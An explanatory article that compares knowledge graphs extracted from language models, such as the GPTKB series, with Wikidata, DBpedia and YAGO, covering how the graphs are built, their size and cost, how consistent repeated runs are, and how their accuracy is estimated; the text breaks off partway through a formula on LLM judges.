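# Knowledge graphs built by language models compared with Wikidata and DBpedia: coverage, accuracy and structure

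## What is a knowledge graph, and what are Wikidata and DBpedia?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that a computer can search. Each fact links one identified thing to another, or to a plain value such as a date. The two best-known open knowledge graphs are Wikidata, which volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia, and DBpedia, which software extracts from Wikipedia's pages. Since 2023, researchers have also built knowledge graphs from large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, by prompting a model to write out facts it learned from its training text. The largest contain about a hundred million facts. How well they compare with Wikidata and DBpedia depends partly on how each graph is built and partly on what people count when measuring them.

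### Facts as triples

Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who in 1945 imagined a machine for linking documents, makes a convenient example. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) chose him as the starting point of *GPTKB*, a graph that they drew from a language model. Here are four facts about him:

- (Vannevar Bush, instance of, human)
- (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT)
- (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett)
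- (Vannevar Bush, birth date, 11 March 1890)

Each line is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Bush, MIT and Everett are entities, particular things that can have facts of their own. A relation is a type of link that can be used with any number of subjects. "Human" is a class, a kind of thing, and the relation "instance of" links an entity to its class. The relation "subclass of" arranges classes in a hierarchy, so that a search for buildings also returns churches. The date is a literal, a plain value with no facts of its own.

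Everett is the object of one triple here and the subject of others, such as those giving its state and population. Shared entities like this link the triples into a graph. Starting from Bush, Hu and colleagues reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

Names are poor identifiers because several people can share one name and one person can have several. Wikidata therefore gives every entity and relation its own identifier, such as Q80 for Tim Berners-Lee and P166 for "award received". Krötzsch (2025) notes in his lecture slides *Knowledge Graphs* that these identifiers work in any language, stay the same when editors change a label, and are not reused after a deletion. A language model outputs names, so anyone who uses one to build a graph has to work out afterwards which names refer to the same entity.

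### How people build the curated graphs

Wikidata, DBpedia and a third graph, YAGO, are curated graphs: their content comes from human editing or from pages that humans wrote.

Wikidata went online in October 2012. Anyone can edit it without an account, and the editors decide among themselves what to store and how to represent it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, steps in only on legal and technical matters. Much of the content comes from bulk imports. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) describes the graph as the joint work of tens of thousands of human and bot contributors. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) lists Wikipedia and the Gene Ontology, a biological database, among the outside sources.

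A Wikidata statement contains more than a triple. One of Krötzsch's examples is the triple (Tim Berners-Lee, award received, Queen Elizabeth Prize). Qualifiers, which are extra pairs of relation and value, add that he received it in 2013, together with Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf among others. References give the source of the claim. A rank (preferred, normal or deprecated) indicates how users should currently treat the statement. In an example from Shenoy and colleagues, the claim that Pluto is a planet remains in Wikidata, but editors have marked it as deprecated, the lowest rank. If two sources give different values for the same fact, Wikidata can store both.

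DBpedia, which dates from 2007, extracts its data from Wikipedia. Many Wikipedia articles have an infobox, a summary panel beside the text, which editors create by filling in a template with pairs such as "birth place: Everett". DBpedia's software turns each pair into a statement, with the article as the subject, the field name as the relation and the field's content as the object. Templates differ in their field names, so contributors write mappings from those names to a common vocabulary. Each subject's identifier comes from the article's title. DBpedia's coverage therefore depends on Wikipedia's, and a mistake in an infobox carries over into the graph.

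YAGO, also from 2007, combines and cleans data from other sources. Its early versions drew on Wikipedia. Recent versions start from Wikidata, put a smaller, tidier hierarchy of classes at the top, and remove facts that break logical rules, such as a person having two birth dates. Wikidata's own classes need tidying because there are so many of them. Zhao and Takeda count 4.9 million Wikidata entities that serve as classes.

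### How large the graphs are

In November 2024, by Krötzsch's figures, Wikidata held over 1.6 billion statements about more than 115 million entities. Its full download contains over 16.3 billion triples but no additional knowledge, because the export format splits each statement into several triples. The statement about Berners-Lee's prize, for example, takes at least seven triples to link the subject, the prize, the year, the fellow winners and the reference. The number of statements is therefore a fairer measure for comparing Wikidata with other graphs.

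More than a third of Wikidata's items describe scholarly works, mostly journal articles. *The Wikidata Query Service Split and its Impact on the Scholarly Graph* (Lubiana, Rasberry and Mietchen) reports about 45 million scholarly items as of August 2025 and 77 million other items, which puts the scholarly share at 37 percent. Most of these records come from WikiCite, a volunteer project that aims to index the scientific literature, and adding them caused a burst of growth in Wikidata between 2017 and 2021. *Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), a study of a later GPTKB graph, puts scholarly articles at 38 percent of Wikidata, humans at 10 percent and astronomical objects at 7 percent. A comparison against all of Wikidata therefore tests, for more than a third of the entities, whether a model can recall bibliographic records.

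The scholarly records also strained the software that answers queries. On 20 January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation finished moving them to their own query service, although editors still work on a single Wikidata. In *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, an opinion piece in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bluerasberry (2026) complains that Wikidata spent ten years turning away new data projects for lack of capacity. Bluerasberry works on the scholarly tools and declares an interest. If the complaint is right, some of the gaps in Wikidata are due more to server limits than to a lack of willing contributors.

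DBpedia's size is harder to determine. The latest release with published figures, described in OpenLink Software's *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* (2025), has 1.32 billion triples and 33.3 million entities, down from 42.1 million entities in the December 2022 release. Hu and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both use a far smaller figure, 3.8 million entities, which probably comes from an early edition. Different definitions of an entity may explain part of the gap. According to *About DBpedia 2016–04 Edition*, that year's English graph described 6 million things, or 16.9 million including redirect pages, category pages and similar items. The 33.3 million may well include many such items.

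The choice of DBpedia release matters for any comparison with a language model's graph. Ghosh and colleagues describe their graph, which has 6.1 million entities, as on a par with DBpedia, but it has less than a fifth as many entities as the 2025 release.

| Graph | Date | Entities | Facts | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | November 2024 | over 115 million | over 1.6 billion statements | Krötzsch |
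| YAGO 4.5 | 2024 | 50 million | 140 million triples | Ghosh and colleagues |
| DBpedia, latest release | June 2025 | 33.3 million | 1.32 billion triples | OpenLink Software |
| DBpedia, as GPTKB papers count it | early edition | 3.8 million | 75 million triples | Ghosh and colleagues |

### Facts inside a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, rather than triples. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. If the training text often connects Vannevar Bush's birth with Everett, "Everett" becomes a likely continuation of "Vannevar Bush was born in". When researchers say that a model holds a fact in its parameters, they mean roughly that a suitable prompt makes the right answer probable. A differently worded prompt can bring out a different answer. The model has no rows to look up or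 lists to count, and it doesn't record which document a fact came from.

So it is hard to find out what information a model holds by asking it directly. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT "How many individual persons do you know?" and got a vague reply, but the graph they obtained from one of OpenAI's models contained 1.2 million people.

Questions that combine many facts are hard for a similar reason. In November 2024, Krötzsch asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for the ten largest cities with a female mayor. It got only Tokyo right. Berlin and Bogotá had changed mayors, and the other seven cities, including Paris, were too small. In Wikidata, a single query can fetch cities, populations, mayors and the mayors' gender, and sort the result. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the example shows an advantage of storing facts in a graph rather than in a model's parameters, which is that one query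 can combine them.

The idea of building a knowledge graph from raw text is much older than today's language models. In 1998 Sergey Brin built DIPRE, a system that started from a few known pairs of book and author, searched the web for the wording that connected them, used that wording to find new pairs, and then repeated the process. Larger systems followed. ReVerb (2011) used verb phrases from web sentences as relations, with no fixed list of relations. NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning) ran continuously at Carnegie Mellon University from 2010, adding to its own store of facts. By Hu and colleagues' count, ReVerb ended up with 15 million triples and NELL with 12 million, and neither was used as much as Wikidata or DBpedia.

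In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace a knowledge base. Their test, LAMA, used about 50,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as "Dante was born in ___", made from triples and question-answer pairs. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did about as well as a conventional extraction system that had some help in finding the right entities.

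LAMA led to many similar tests, and Hu and colleagues object to all of them because they can only find facts that the tester thought to ask about. They found, for example, that the model they studied contained a good deal of information about art periods and hobbies, which existing graphs do not cover. The GPTKB series (2024 to 2026) grew out of that objection and uses the model's own answers to choose what to ask next.

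### Precision, recall and the open world

Two numbers do most of the work in comparisons between graphs:

- precision = correct triples in the graph ÷ all triples in the graph
- recall = reference triples that the graph contains ÷ all triples in the reference set

In an invented example, a model produces 40 triples about Vannevar Bush, and 30 of them are true. Wikidata has 60 triples about him, including 12 of the model's true ones. The model's precision is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, and its recall against Wikidata is 12 out of 60, or 20 percent. The model's other 18 true triples don't count toward recall because Wikidata lacks them.

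Facts missing from Wikidata can lower the model's measured precision, though, if an evaluator treats them as false. Someone who checks the model's output against Wikidata alone, and counts every triple that Wikidata lacks as an error, gets a precision of 12 out of 40, or 30 percent.

Whether a missing fact can be treated as false depends on the kind of data. An airline's passenger list is complete by design, so anyone not on it has no seat. Database researchers call this reasoning the closed-world assumption. Knowledge graphs use the open-world assumption, under which a missing fact may be true or false. If Wikidata lists no children for someone, that person may have had none, or no editor may have entered them. Editors can record that someone had no children with a "no value" entry. Hu and colleagues note that Wikidata, YAGO and DBpedia all remain incomplete, so the difference often matters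 in practice.

The assumption also applies to graphs built from language models. A fact may be missing from such a graph because the model does not contain it or because the prompts failed to elicit it. Since nobody has a complete list of true facts, evaluators have to estimate precision by sampling triples and looking for outside evidence on each one.

### Recalling and reading

There are two ways to get triples out of a language model. One is to give it a document, such as a news article or a company report, and ask for the facts in it. This continues the work of NELL and ReVerb, but language models are much better at extracting facts from text. A person can check each triple against the passage it came from, and the graph covers what the documents cover.

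The other is to give the model only a name and ask it to recall what it can. Hu and colleagues built GPTKB this way. The method needs no collection of texts and can reach anything the model learned well enough in training, but its answers come without a source passage. They also kept existing graphs out of the process, and did not use Wikidata even to tell apart entities with similar names.

A graph built by a large language model is not independent of the curated graphs, because the model's training text very probably includes Wikipedia. Ghosh and colleagues found image file names in their graph as the values of relations such as "logo" and "signature", and think the model memorised them from sources like Wikipedia or Wikidata.

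## How is a knowledge graph built from what a language model remembers?

To build the GPTKB graphs, a program prompts a language model for facts about one entity, picks out the other entities in the answer, and repeats the process for each of them. This kind of prompting is usually called elicitation. A separate stage, consolidation, merges duplicate entities, relations and classes, either after the prompting ends or while it continues.

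### One turn of the loop

The first GPTKB started from a single name, Vannevar Bush. In the final version of the paper, now titled *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the full prompt. It asks the model (GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model) for all the facts it knows about the subject, as triples, and adds these instructions:

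- A very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more, and a less popular one as few as 5 or 10.
- If the model doesn't know the subject, or the subject is not a named entity, the answer should be an empty list.
- At least one triple should use the relation "instance of", so that each entity gets a class.
- Answers should be brief, and a fact with several objects should become several triples.

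Hu and colleagues included the numbers because the model otherwise returned lists of about the same length for every subject, when someone like Einstein should have far more facts than most people. They also used a setting that forces the output into a fixed format, which stops the model from adding descriptions around the triples.

The model returned 41 triples for Bush. The program then uses a second prompt to have the model sort a list of objects into named entities (people, organisations, works of art) and other objects (dates, web addresses, long phrases). It adds each new named entity to the back of a queue and leaves everything else as a literal.

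This sorting step keeps the loop from drifting into translations and facts about words, as early attempts did. Ordinary software for finding names didn't solve the problem, because most of it was trained on whole sentences and the objects here are bare phrases. Even a good model can't sort some phrases without context. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, give the example of 01099, a postcode in Dresden and also the name of a band. Their version of the loop shows the model the whole triple so it can tell which is meant.

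The queue is first in, first out, so the loop finishes everything one step from Bush before it starts on anything two steps away. Each step outward is a layer. MIT leads to Richard Feynman, as a notable alumnus, and Massachusetts leads to the Boston Tea Party. In the later graph that Hu, Nguyen and colleagues present in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, the Japanese city of Nara, reached through Honshu, is in layer 5, and its temple Todai-ji is in layer 6. The actual order is less strict because the program sends prompts for many entities at once (up to a million for the first GPTKB). For the later graph, the team recomputed each entity's shortest path back to Bush afterwards.

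The model often followed the instruction about empty lists. In the first run, the program prompted for 5.8 million names, and the model returned nothing for half of them. Some of those names were presumably too obscure, and others were probably phrases that the sorting step had mistaken for names.

The numbers in the prompt also affected how many triples the model produced. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 entities have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50, both numbers that appear in the prompt, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. The amount of information about each entity, and the graph's total size, therefore depend partly on how the researchers worded the prompt. For the latest GPTKB, they lowered the figure for popular subjects to between 25 and 50. When they tried that prompt on 100 random entities with GPT-5.1, the median answer had 47 triples, near the top of the range meant for very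 popular subjects.

### Relations first, or a schema first

*Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of crawling a model. Its system, LMCRAWL, ran on GPT-3 and used one prompt to list an entity's relations, such as "affiliation, birth place, award" for Bush, then a further prompt for each relation. An entity with 20 relations would need 21 prompts, where GPTKB needs one. Over 5.8 million entities, that would mean about 120 million prompts instead of about 6 million, and Hu and colleagues dropped the two-stage design because it does not scale. Using a single prompt gives them less control over coverage, because the model can leave out a relation that it would have filled in correctly if the prompt had named it.

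Parović, Li and Du (2025) built graphs of single domains in *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*. The model first writes a schema, a plan of the classes and relations the domain needs, and then fills it in. They added chain-of-verification prompting, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and corrects the draft. The graphs reached tens of thousands of entities, but hallucinations became more common as the procedure went on. The researchers think this could limit the practical use of large graphs built this way.

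A schema keeps relation names consistent, but it limits the graph to the kinds of facts planned for in advance. Hu and colleagues criticized LAMA and similar tests for the same limitation. GPTKB has no schema, so its first graph had 788,000 different relation names before consolidation, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf".

### The three large GPTKB graphs

The first GPTKB was quick and cheap to build, but its quality was lower than the team had hoped. Some entities had more than 100,000 triples, nearly all of them invented. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built *GPTKB v1.5* by running the same procedure with a much stronger model, GPT-4.1.

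Both graphs identify entities by name alone, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* become one entity, while "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" become two. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a one-sentence description, and includes the description when prompting for facts. A model also compares each new mention with the five most similar entities already in the graph, then merges it with one of them or adds it as new.

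Matching each mention against the graph as it grows makes construction much slower, because each decision depends on earlier ones. If the program handled two mentions of the same new entity at once, it would find no match for either and add both as new. The team estimated that 38 million such decisions would take a year with an existing method. They finished in 70 days by running decisions in parallel only where a clash was unlikely.

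| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | 32,000 | 67,000 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Fees to OpenAI | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

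The relation and class counts for the first GPTKB come from the paper's final version. A December 2024 version listed only 1,804 relations and 473 classes for the same crawl because the team had merged similar names far more aggressively.

GPTKB 2.0 uses GPT-5.1 to state facts and write descriptions. To sort objects into entities and literals and to compare entities, it uses the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which did about as well as GPT-5.1 on those tasks. The run took 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models, against a little over 9 million for v1.5, although it produced fewer than half as many triples. Most of the calls were small, and the 33.7 million used to sort objects made up only 22.6 percent of the cost, while the million used to generate facts made up 59.5 percent.

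None of the three runs finished on its own. The team stopped the first two after ten layers, at about 100 million triples each. GPTKB 2.0 stopped after requesting facts about roughly a million entities, which left some 600,000 that appear only as objects in other entities' triples. The sizes in the table therefore depend more on the team's budget than on how much the models hold. In 2024, Hu and colleagues estimated that a full run with GPT-4o would cost $825,000, assuming that a model's stock of facts grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Nobody has tested that assumption with a run of that size.

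### What a correct triple costs

Heiko Paulheim's 2018 paper *How much is a triple?* estimated what existing knowledge graphs had cost to make. Hu and colleagues summarise its estimates as $2 to $6 per triple in manual projects and $0.01 to $0.15 in automated ones, and they put the first GPTKB at $0.0001 per correct triple. The cost per correct triple can be calculated the same way for all three graphs, by dividing the fees by the number of triples that an LLM judge (a language model that checks a triple against web pages) found to be true.

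- GPTKB: $3,500 ÷ 31 percent of 101 million = $0.00011
- GPTKB v1.5: $14,136 ÷ 75.5 percent of 100 million = $0.00019
- GPTKB 2.0: $6,992 ÷ 92.8 percent of 38.4 million = $0.00020

So the later graphs cost about twice as much per correct triple as the first, but they are still 50 to 750 times cheaper than Paulheim's automated projects. These figures are rough because the judging procedure changed between versions, and the first graph's cost per correct triple falls to $0.00004 if triples that the judge called plausible also count as correct. Duplicates make v1.5 in particular look cheaper than it is, since a fact stated under two names for the same person counts twice.

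The bigger difficulty is that the two sets of estimates cover different things. The GPTKB figures include only fees to OpenAI. They leave out the researchers' time, the checking, and the cost of training the models, except for whatever share OpenAI recovers through its prices. Paulheim's estimates for manual graphs cover much more. One such project is Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and specialists entered by hand. Paulheim (2019) gives its total development cost as $120 million, for about 1,000 person-years of work and 21 million axioms and rules, which comes to $5.71 each. A rule can do more than a triple, since one rule may imply thousands of facts. Wikidata's volunteers are unpaid, so $2 to $6 is an estimate of what such labour is worth. The estimates for automated projects, at a cent or so per triple, are probably too low to include the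 work of the people who wrote the Wikipedia pages that DBpedia draws on.

The cost gap would probably remain in a fairer comparison that included salaries. Adding a hypothetical $200,000 in salaries would bring GPTKB 2.0's cost to about $0.006 per correct triple, still below the bottom of Paulheim's range for automated projects.

### Does the loop ever end?

A loop that keeps finding new entities might run forever, particularly if the model starts generating entities that don't exist. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on topics small enough to finish: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. They used the GPTKB prompt and added an instruction to return an empty list for any subject outside the topic. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic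 in English, starting from the same seed entity each time (Hammurabi, for Babylon).

All 30 runs ended on their own within a few hours. The average Babylon run found 1,670 entities and 11,671 triples and went 20 layers deep, compared with 274 entities and 8 layers for DAX 40. The runs for the first GPTKB and v1.5 stopped after ten layers, so both graphs probably cover a narrow topic near Vannevar Bush fairly fully, but a topic as broad as Babylon would still have been growing when they stopped.

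Other languages and models gave worse results. When Giordano and Razniewski translated the prompt into nine other languages, the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours, mostly because the model kept producing longer variants of the same name. For example, "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam, a neighbour of Babylon) was followed by "governo di Elam durante il periodo babilonese". Of five other models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the small European model Teuken 7B did not finish in 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had by then produced 2.5 million triples about Babylon, most of them invented. It had made up Wikidata-style identifiers and treated them as entities, and its output included subjects as remote as the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to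 the end of a king's name, and each new version counted as a new entity.

These failures don't seem to be inherent to a particular language or model. In November 2026, *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) introduced a tool that lets anyone run the loop on a topic of their choice. Babylon runs in German and Italian ended without trouble when Llama 3.3 70B generated the facts. Gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in an hour in the earlier study, hit a six-hour limit. It returned about 24 triples per entity, compared with 6 before, and longer answers add more names to the queue.

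The largest run known to have ended by itself is also from that paper. It was limited to the topic of Germany, started from Berlin, used Google's Gemma 4 26B for every step, and stopped after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples. No run without a topic limit has ended by itself so far, and Giordano and Razniewski point out that a single subject on which the model keeps inventing names would be enough to keep a run from ending.

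### Do two runs give the same graph?

Two runs with identical settings give graphs of similar size but rather different content. The number of entities in the ten Babylon runs varied by about 12 percent around the average. Giordano and Razniewski measured overlap by dividing the number of entities two runs share by the number of different entities across both. If one run finds Hammurabi, Nebuchadnezzar and Marduk Temple, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk, they share one entity out of four, because the two names for the temple count as different entities. This gives a score of 0.25. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for *The Big Bang Theory* and 0.51 for the DAX 40. For two runs of equal size, a score of 0.33 means that half of each run's entities are also in the other.

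Exact matching understates the agreement between runs because it treats Marduk Temple and Temple of Marduk as different entities. When names with nearly the same meaning also counted as matches, 58 percent of entities in a Babylon run had a match in another run. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but variably expressed, though their data suggest that wording accounts for the smaller part of the differences. Comparing two Babylon runs, they found 1,060 entities in one that had no exact match in the other, and only 152 of these had a close match. They also checked 20 missing entities by hand. Five were in the other run under a slightly different name, and two were there as literals. Ten were missing because the entity that should have led to them was also missing, so an omission early in the loop can remove a whole branch of the graph.

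Obscure entities are the least stable from one run to the next. In the Babylon runs, the overlap was 0.22 for entities that the researchers could not find on Wikidata and 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most Wikidata statements. So the entities that a model's graph could add to Wikidata are also the most likely to disappear in the next run.

The output also varies when the same prompt is repeated. Hu and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini the prompt about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It returned about 21 triples in 52 cases and about 38 in 32 cases, so there seem to be two typical lengths of answer. The short answers contained 1,116 triples in total, of which only 79 were distinct.

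The choice of seed, the entity a run starts from, makes little difference. Hu and colleagues had called their choice of Vannevar Bush arbitrary, and in the Babylon experiments ten runs from ten different seeds, including minor deities and a type of boundary stone, agreed with one another as well as ten runs that all started from Hammurabi. Raising the temperature, which sets how random the model's word choices are, from 0 to 1 had no visible effect either. The prompt's language mattered far more. Among the runs that finished, Turkish gave 412 entities and Russian 6,016, and after translation into English only 28 percent of entities had a close match in another language's run. The choice of model also matters. In a short test on Babylon, Giordano and colleagues got 10 triples per entity from Llama 3.3 70B and 106 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

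The evidence so far is mixed on whether disambiguating entities during the run makes the results more consistent. Over three Babylon runs with Llama 3.3, merging entities during the run cut the variation in the number of triples from 14 percent to 4 percent, but for *The Big Bang Theory* the variation rose from 6 percent to 18 percent. Merging also took about eight times as many calls per triple.

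Combining several runs makes the results more consistent. Giordano and Razniewski split nine Babylon runs into groups of three and kept only the entities that all three runs in a group found. The share of entities with a close match in another group rose to 75 percent, from 58 percent for single runs. In the graphs they released, they kept only the triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs, which left 12,738 of 53,320 triples for Babylon. Of the full set, 32,461 appeared in only one run and 1,160 in all ten, though reworded triples were counted as different ones.

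The study did not check how many of the triples were true, so it can't show whether the recurring triples are more accurate than the others. Each of the large GPTKB graphs comes from a single run, and three runs of v1.5 would have cost about $42,000.

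## How is a knowledge graph's accuracy measured, and how do Wikidata and DBpedia score?

A knowledge graph's accuracy here means its precision, the share of its triples that are correct. No one can check a hundred million triples by hand, so researchers estimate accuracy from a random sample. They check each sampled triple against some evidence and calculate a range that accounts for sampling error. If 189 of 200 triples are correct, for example, the estimate is 94.5 percent and the range is about 90 to 97 percent.

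Estimates of the share of correct triples are about 85 to 88 percent for DBpedia and 95 to 99 percent for early versions of YAGO, though the definition of an error differs between studies. The broadest study of Wikidata's quality relies on indirect signs, such as deleted statements, which don't yield an accuracy figure.

### From a sample to a range

The textbook formula for the range, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct triples in the sample, n is the number of triples checked, and 1.96 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence level. For 189 correct triples out of 200, it gives 91.3 to 97.7 percent.

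The formula goes wrong when nearly every triple in the sample is correct, which is common for curated graphs. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, show this with three samples from a graph that is 90 percent correct:

- 30 triples, all correct: the range is 100 to 100 percent, which looks like certainty.
- 55 triples, 53 correct: the range is 91.6 to 101.2 percent, so it passes 100 and still misses the true value.
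- 140 triples, 126 correct: the range is 85.2 to 94.8 percent, which is reasonable.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula (z stands for 1.96):

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 189 correct triples out of 200, p is 0.945 and the steps are:

- divisor: 1 + 3.84/200 = 1.0192
- centre: (0.945 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.9366
- distance to either end: 1.96 × √(0.000260 + 0.000024) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.0324
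- range: 0.9366 ± 0.0324, or 90.4 to 96.9 percent

The centre is a little below 94.5 percent because the formula shifts every estimate towards 50 percent, and shifts estimates from small samples the most. This keeps the range from going above 100 percent. For the sample of 30 correct triples, the Wilson range is 88.7 to 100 percent, which includes the true value.

The 95 percent means that if many people each drew their own sample and did this calculation, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true accuracy. People tend to misread it as a 95 percent chance that the true accuracy lies in the one range they have. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative that does support that reading. It starts from an assumption about how likely each level of accuracy was before anyone checked a triple. The two methods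 often need about the same amount of work. To get within 5 points either way on a DBpedia sample, the Bayesian method needed 182 checked triples on average and the Wilson method needed 190.

How many triples you need to check to estimate a graph's accuracy depends more on the accuracy itself than on the graph's size, which makes almost no difference. Marchesin and Silvello needed no more checks for an artificial graph of 101 million triples than for small graphs. With the Wilson method, estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points took about 41 triples for a YAGO sample that was 99 percent correct and 378 for a test set that was 54 percent correct. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many triples.

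These ranges account only for chance in which triples were sampled. Checking more triples narrows them but does not correct errors caused by annotator mistakes or by leaving part of the graph out of the sample.

### Triples or entities

Drawing single triples at random is simple, but checking them is slow. Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) point out in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* that an annotator may get a fact about an actor followed by one about a town, and so has to identify each subject separately. Identifying an entity is usually estimated to take 45 seconds, and checking a fact about it another 25.

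Many researchers therefore draw entities first and check a few triples about each, usually three to five. To weight every triple equally, they make an entity with 40 triples ten times as likely to be drawn as one with 4. In the 2025 paper's simulations on DBpedia, estimating accuracy to within 5 points this way took 234 triples and 2.7 hours, compared with 190 triples and 3.6 hours when drawing single triples.

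It takes more triples because facts about the same entity are often right or wrong together. If a program has confused two people called John Smith, most of the facts it lists for one of them will be wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size in the formula by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of triples per entity and ρ measures how similar the verdicts for one entity are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 200 triples in the example came from 40 entities with 5 triples each, and ρ is 0.25, the divisor is 2. The sample is then worth only 100 independent triples, and the range widens from 90.4–96.9 percent to 88.2–97.5 percent.

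The estimate changes much more if every entity has the same weight. Suppose 99 entities in a graph of 100 have 10 triples each, of which 9 are correct, and the last has 1,010 triples, of which 101 are correct. Overall, 992 of the 2,000 triples are correct, or about 50 percent. The mean accuracy per entity is 89 percent, because the last entity has only a hundredth of the weight. The first GPTKB had entities much like the last entity in this example, with huge numbers of invented triples.

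Average accuracy by entity is more useful to someone who looks up one entity at a time, and average accuracy by triple to someone who queries the whole graph. In DBpedia the gap between the two is probably small, with the average by entity higher. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, found that DBpedia entities with more triples were slightly less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.30).

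Another way to save work is to use one human judgment to evaluate several triples. *KGEval* (Ojha and Talukdar, 2016) does this with logical rules. If a person confirms that Joe Louis Arena is the home stadium of the Red Wings, a program can infer that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team. Later researchers mostly went back to plain sampling, because the rules can spread one wrong judgment to many triples.

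### Who decides whether a triple is true?

At least three lay workers judged each fact in the DBpedia sample in these studies. The researchers combined the judgments by majority vote, giving more weight to workers who had done well on a separate set of facts that experts supervised.

Annotators need a rule for what counts as an error. The triple (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Massachusetts) is true but vague, because Bush was born in Everett, Massachusetts. Martinelli and colleagues, who checked links from medical terms to a standard vocabulary, counted a link as wrong if a more specific one existed. Under a similar rule, the triple would be an error. Annotators also have to decide whether to count outdated facts as errors, such as a footballer's former club listed as the current one.

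Most of the sampling studies use two labels, correct and incorrect. Hu and colleagues used four for the first GPTKB. Here are examples of each:

- True: the evidence states the fact, as with (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett).
- Plausible: the fact fits the evidence, but the evidence doesn't state it. An article about an American engineer may never mention that he spoke English.
- Implausible: nothing rules the fact out, but the evidence makes it unlikely, as with (Vannevar Bush, occupation, ballet dancer).
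- False: the evidence contradicts the fact, as with (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Chicago).

With only two labels, the annotator has to mark unsupported facts as either correct or incorrect. Marking them incorrect treats a lack of evidence as evidence against the fact, which is the closed-world assumption again. Marking them all correct would accept any claim that nobody has written about, including invented ones. The choice matters most for obscure entities, where the evidence is often a page or two. Two studies that both report "precision" may therefore differ by tens of points only because one counts plausible triples as correct.

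A three-label scheme can have the same problem. In *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) let annotators label triples valid, unsure or invalid, then merged unsure with invalid before calculating their results. That suited their purpose of finding triples clean enough to turn into sentences, but it makes DBpedia look less accurate than it would if the unsure triples were left out.

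### Language models as judges

Checking by hand is too slow for studies that compare many graphs or need results for each type of entity, so those studies often use an LLM judge. A program turns the triple into a web search and gives a language model the short extracts (snippets) that the search engine displays. The model then picks one of the labels. Because it receives only the snippets, it may label a triple unsupported when the evidence is deep in a long page.

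A judge can also misread the evidence, or get the facts wrong if it has none. In a 2026 paper, Marchesin and colleagues tested four open models on the DBpedia sample without web search, so the models had to judge from memory. People had found 85 percent of the triples correct. Based on the models' verdicts, the figure was 47 percent (DeepSeek-V3), 48 percent (Mistral NeMo), 57 percent (Cohere's Command R) and 72 percent (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-4o did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.

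The models' errors partly cancel out, so the best estimate need not come from the best judge. The share of triples that a judge accepts is

accepted = a × S + (1 − a) × F

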